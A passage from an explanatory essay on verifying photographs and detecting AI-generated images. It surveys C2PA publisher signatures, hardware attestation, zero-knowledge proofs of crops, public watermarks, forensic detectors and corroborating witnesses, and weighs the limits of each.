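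Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, launched a test version in July 2026, starting with photographs. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign their pictures. The certificate company SSL.com gave Suspilne two kinds of certificate, one for the C2PA record and one for an identity assertion naming Suspilne as the publisher. Readers click a "cr" mark to see the details.

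Under this arrangement, more than one party attests to the content. The camera maker's system signs what the camera records, and Suspilne vouches for what it publishes. A forger can put Suspilne's logo on a fabricated video but can't add Suspilne's signature. Suspilne's general producer goes too far, though, in saying that its original content can now be "quickly distinguished from synthetic content". A publisher can sign a synthetic picture by mistake, as the BBC's experience with the Haiti video suggests, and unsigned footage from a bystander may be real.

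In October 2026, the UK government announced that it would trial C2PA credentials on some of its digital content for a few weeks. It told the public that the credentials would show whether the content came from government and "has not been changed in a misleading way". The government can confirm that it published a video, but validators don't judge whether a change is misleading, and the government is not a neutral judge of its own videos. It also sends readers to check the credentials on Adobe's Inspect website, which kept accepting the forged Nikon picture for months after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

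Publisher signing is therefore most useful against impersonation. It also depends on the newsroom's software and equipment. 小寺 (2026) notes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a report on a provenance conference held in Tokyo on 13 October, that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialised news-editing programs don't. A broadcaster's storage systems, video servers and encoders also have to keep the record intact. One task recommended to broadcasters was to measure how many credentials get through.

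### Which program ran, and who tested it?

An outsider can also check the tool itself. Hardware attestation, which Google uses before certifying a Pixel 10's signing keys, lets a phone's secure hardware confirm which app is running. This allows an independent developer who doesn't make phones to offer a camera app that signs its photos.

The company Succinct has made such a system, ZCAM, for other developers to put into their iPhone apps. Apple's attestation service confirms that the signing key came from the phone's secure hardware and that nobody has altered the app. Succinct's *FAQs* say it should be "100% impossible" to imitate the signature, but that this relies on Apple's and Google's services working as intended. According to Succinct, the main danger is that someone could feed the app a picture the camera never took. The company also concedes that ZCAM can't detect a photograph of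 a photograph. The Android version works as a camera but doesn't yet have hardware attestation. The evidence therefore still comes from the phone maker, even when an independent developer makes the app.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing what the program does. Jang proposes adding an attestation to the manifest, so that a validator could see that a specific, certified firmware version signed the picture. On Nikon's Z6III, such an attestation would have correctly shown that the pug picture came from a camera running Nikon's genuine firmware.

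Someone therefore has to examine the program, as researchers can with the software on Apple's servers. An outside auditor has also examined Apple's controls over setting up those servers, and Apple (2026) published the report. But the audit period ended on 30 April 2026, more than four months before Apple announced Reference Image.

An accredited laboratory could do the same for cameras. The independent evaluation of the Pixel's security chip shows that this is practical for a component. A useful test of a whole camera would try to get it to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Such a test might have caught the Z6III's flaw before Nikon sold the feature to news organisations. It would also fill a gap in the Conformance Program, which relies largely on companies' own reports. But the maker usually pays the laboratory, and a result for one firmware version is weak evidence about the next. Young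 and colleagues recommend that specialists continually try to break both the C2PA specification and the products that use it, which would deal better with updates.

Public logs could expose mistakes by certificate issuers. Website certificates already go into searchable public logs that can't be altered undetected, so the owner of a web address can discover that an issuer has given someone else a certificate for it. The Conformance Program's public registry lists approved products and issuers. A similar log of individual certificates would let Nikon notice one issued in its name that it hadn't requested.

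Proving that a certificate is in such a log takes little data. If the operator arranges n certificates in a tree of hashes, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes, which for a billion certificates is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Google's use of a new certificate for each photograph is a harder problem, because the log would need an entry for every picture anyone took. A correct entry also shows only that an issuer certified a key, so it would not reveal faulty firmware.

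### Proving a crop

Suppose the mechanic's photograph also shows another customer's number plate, and the receptionist crops it out. With ordinary Content Credentials, the customer has only the editing program's statement that it changed nothing else.

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the tool's statement about its own output. *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) is an early example. The editor attaches a short proof that the edited picture was made from a signed original using only permitted changes, and anyone can check the proof without seeing what the editor removed.

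Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, state exactly what such a proof has to show. The public information is the cropped picture x, the editing operation f (here, "keep this rectangle") and the camera's public key vk. The editor also has two secrets, the full photograph w and its signature σ. The proof shows that the editor knows a w and a σ for which

SigVerify(vk, w, σ) = 1 and f(w) = x

In words, the signature is valid for the full photograph, and cropping the full photograph produces the published one. The customer never receives w, so the number plate stays hidden.

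To make the proof, the receptionist's computer records every step of both calculations and encodes the steps as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3z² + 2z + 7 but with far more terms. If every step is right, a certain combination of these polynomials is zero everywhere. If one step is wrong, the combination can be zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. A test at a random point therefore misses the mistake with a probability of at most

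d / |F|

where |F| is the number of points to choose from. With a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ points, that is less than one in 10²⁹. The computer has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the random point, so it can't adjust them to pass.

The crop is easy to prove. Most of the computation goes into showing that the signature belongs to the full photograph, because the computer has to prove that it hashed the whole picture, about 90 megabytes for 30 megapixels. The common SHA-256 hash is far too slow for this, so Datta and colleagues have the camera use a different hash, built from simple additions and multiplications.

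| System | Largest picture | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof (2016) | 128 × 128 pixels | A few minutes |
| VerITAS, signed by a camera | 30 megapixels | Under an hour, for about $2.42 of rented computing |
| VerITAS, signed by a powerful server | 30 megapixels | Under 5 minutes, for about $0.09 |
| HyperVerITAS (2026) | 33 megapixels | 6.6 minutes on a laptop |

A server such as OpenAI's can do more of the mathematics when it signs, which leaves less for the editor to prove. Either way, a reader's browser can check a VerITAS proof in about two seconds.

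The laptop result comes from Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*. Their system needed 27 gigabytes of memory, while VerITAS ran out of memory on the same laptop with anything larger than 4 megapixels. Greiner and colleagues had to extend the public VerITAS code to handle full-colour pictures, so a version by its original developers might have performed better. They also found that VerITAS could leak details of the original picture when an editor converts it to black and white, and they fixed that leak. Their prototype handles only cropping and conversion to black and white.

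*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler method that handles only crops. The camera divides the photograph into blocks and signs each one together with its position. The receptionist, who needs no key, adds up the signatures of the blocks inside the crop, and the sum serves as one short signature for the crop. The camera also signs the original dimensions, so the customer can see how much of the picture is missing. But a 30-megapixel photograph contains nearly 470,000 of the standard 8 by 8 pixel blocks, so a camera would probably use larger blocks and allow less precise crops. The signature also fails if a website compresses or shrinks the picture, and combining cropping with compression efficiently is still an open problem.

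Proofs about a few numbers take much less computation than proofs about millions of pixels. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proving that a photograph was taken near a certain landmark took 0.64 seconds and produced a 768-byte proof. C2PA has no standard assertion for such proofs, so the paper defines its own.

All these methods remove the need to trust the editing program, but not the need to trust the camera, so a proof about the pug picture would have passed. VerITAS and HyperVerITAS would also require camera makers to adopt a new hash, so they can't help with photographs already signed in the usual way. A permitted edit such as a crop can also mislead, as the one that removed the front row of French footballers did.

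### A watermark that anyone can check

Most files that reach a customer have no record to examine. Of 31,734 results from the Japanese company Uravation's online image checker, 87.3% were for images with no record of AI generation, capture or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). People choose which images to submit, so the figure doesn't describe images in general.

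A watermark can survive when a provenance record is lost, but the company that applies it normally controls the detector, as Google does with SynthID. An independent check would require a detector that anyone could run and inspect.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a watermark can survive ordinary handling, be impossible to forge without the secret key, and be checkable by anyone with a public key. No existing scheme had all three properties. Three of the five researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which makes SynthID.

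They proved that a watermark with all three could exist if its components were good enough. The generator calculates a fingerprint e of the picture x, signs the fingerprint, and hides both in the picture as a watermark:

e = Fingerprint(x)
σ = Sign(secret key, e)
marked picture = Hide(x, e and σ)

Anyone can then extract e and σ, check the signature with the public key, and calculate a new fingerprint from the picture. If the signature is valid and the two fingerprints are close, the watermark belongs to this picture. The fingerprint serves the same purpose as C2PA's hard binding but tolerates compression.

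One obstacle is that a common type of signature takes at least 512 bits, while the open watermark that Fairoze and colleagues considered could hold at most 200. They don't expect this to prevent signing, because the watermark could point to a database instead, but the check would then fail whenever the database was offline.

The fingerprint is a much bigger obstacle. If the detector is public, so is the program that calculates the fingerprint, and an attacker can study it to make a different picture match. The mark would then appear valid on a picture the generator never produced. Fairoze and colleagues measured how well fingerprint programs separate matching pairs of pictures from unrelated ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. One of the best programs scored 0.986 on ordinary pictures. After deliberate changes of at most 4 out of 255 to each colour value, it scored 0.057,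 which means it got nearly every pair the wrong way round.

Apple had a similar experience in 2021 with NeuralHash, a fingerprint program for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Apple put the program on users' own devices, and researchers soon found ways to make unrelated images match.

The result doesn't rule out a successful design. The two best fingerprint programs in the test dated from 2022 and 2023, and the more capable programs resisted tampering somewhat better, so newer models may improve on them. But even a successful design would protect only against forgery and accidental loss. Someone who wanted to pass off an AI picture as a photograph could still try to remove the mark.

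For now, a company must either keep its detector secret, which leaves it as the only party that can attest to its tool's output, or publish the detector, which helps forgers.

### Judging by appearance

A forensic detector needs no cooperation from the toolmaker, so it is the most independent of the automatic methods, though probably also the least reliable. It looks for traces in the pixels, such as unusual noise or inconsistent lighting, and gives a score.

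In Uravation's data, the checker's judgement by appearance reached 70 or more, its threshold for "likely", for only 39.9% of images with a record of generative AI. Some of the images it missed may have been photographs with small AI edits, which are harder to spot. Media Innovation gives no rate of false alarms, so we can't say how strongly a high score indicates AI use.

The figure shows that a low score is weak evidence that a photograph is real. Generators also keep improving, so a detector's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on next year's pictures. A high score is still a reason for an editor to look more closely.

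### Other witnesses

The scene itself can leave evidence that no toolmaker controls. If an explosion happens in a city street, people film it from different windows with different phones. Investigators can compare the smoke, match the buildings to satellite images and look up the weather. Shadows help too. If a post 2 metres high casts a shadow 3.5 metres long on level ground, the sun's height h above the horizon follows from

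tan h = 2 / 3.5, so h ≈ 30°

At a known place on a known date, the sun is at a given height at most twice, so the investigator has at most two possible times to check against the caption.

Unrelated recordings are strong evidence because each one multiplies the odds that the event happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that each video of an explosion is ten times as likely to turn up if the explosion happened as if it didn't. One video then multiplies the odds by 10, and three independent ones multiply them by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If the same person made all three, the second and third add almost nothing. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the witnesses are unrelated, which matters more now that one person can use AI to generate several views of an event that never took place.

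This work is slow, and experienced people get it wrong. Datta and colleagues recall that a BBC programme presented footage of a military parade rehearsal as the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine. Signed records can speed up checking. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* points out that a record of the time and place of capture makes it easier for a newsroom to verify material that outsiders send in.

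When a mechanic shows a customer a photograph of a brake pad to justify a repair, nobody else will have filmed the pad. But the customer can ask to see it, or take the car to another garage. The opinion of a second mechanic who can't get the job is better evidence than any signature on the first mechanic's photograph.

### "No AI was used"

Readers, picture editors and competition judges increasingly want to know that no AI was involved. This is harder to establish than the opposite. One reliable record of a generative edit is enough to show that someone used AI. To show that nobody did, every step in the picture's history has to be free of it, including steps that left no record. If a photograph went through five steps and an editor was 95% sure of each one independently, the editor could be only

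0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

sure of the whole.

The words also need a definition. Phones routinely merge several frames and reduce noise with trained models, so hardly any phone picture would qualify under a strict reading. The table below uses the narrower claim that no generative model created or changed what the picture shows.

| Evidence | What it is based on | What the customer still has to trust | Can it rule out generative AI? |
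|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | A hash and a clock | Everything about the picture except its latest date | No, unless the picture predates generative models |
| Signature of a person or publisher | What the signer saw or checked | The signer's honesty and care | Only as testimony |
| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | The phone maker, and what the program does | No |
| Laboratory test | A sample of the product | Later versions, and attacks nobody tried | No, since the laboratory never sees the picture |
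| Zero-knowledge proof of edits | The calculation from a signed original | The camera | Yes for the edits, no for the original |
| Public watermark | A mark from a known generator | The strength of the fingerprint | No, since other generators may add no mark |
| Forensic detector | Traces in the pixels | The detector's error rates | No |
| Several unrelated cameras | The scene | That the witnesses are unrelated | It can make a fake very unlikely |

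The closest option combines a sensor that signs its own pixels with a zero-knowledge proof that an editor only cropped and resized them. If the sensor's key is safe, this rules out any generative step between capture and the edited image. No product offers this yet, though Succinct lists proofs of edits as future work for ZCAM. Somebody could still photograph a screen showing an AI-generated picture, so the scheme would also need a check for that, such as Sony's depth measurement.

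A signed statement that no AI was involved is no substitute. Nemecek and colleagues cite national cybersecurity agencies' guidance that legitimate signers can still sign misleading assertions. Such a statement is as reliable as the signer's word, and more reliable if the signer watched all the work.

Photographs are easier to attest than essays or drawings because they begin at a sensor. Software could record every keystroke as a mechanic types an account of a repair, but the recording would look much the same if the mechanic were copying the words from a chatbot on another screen.
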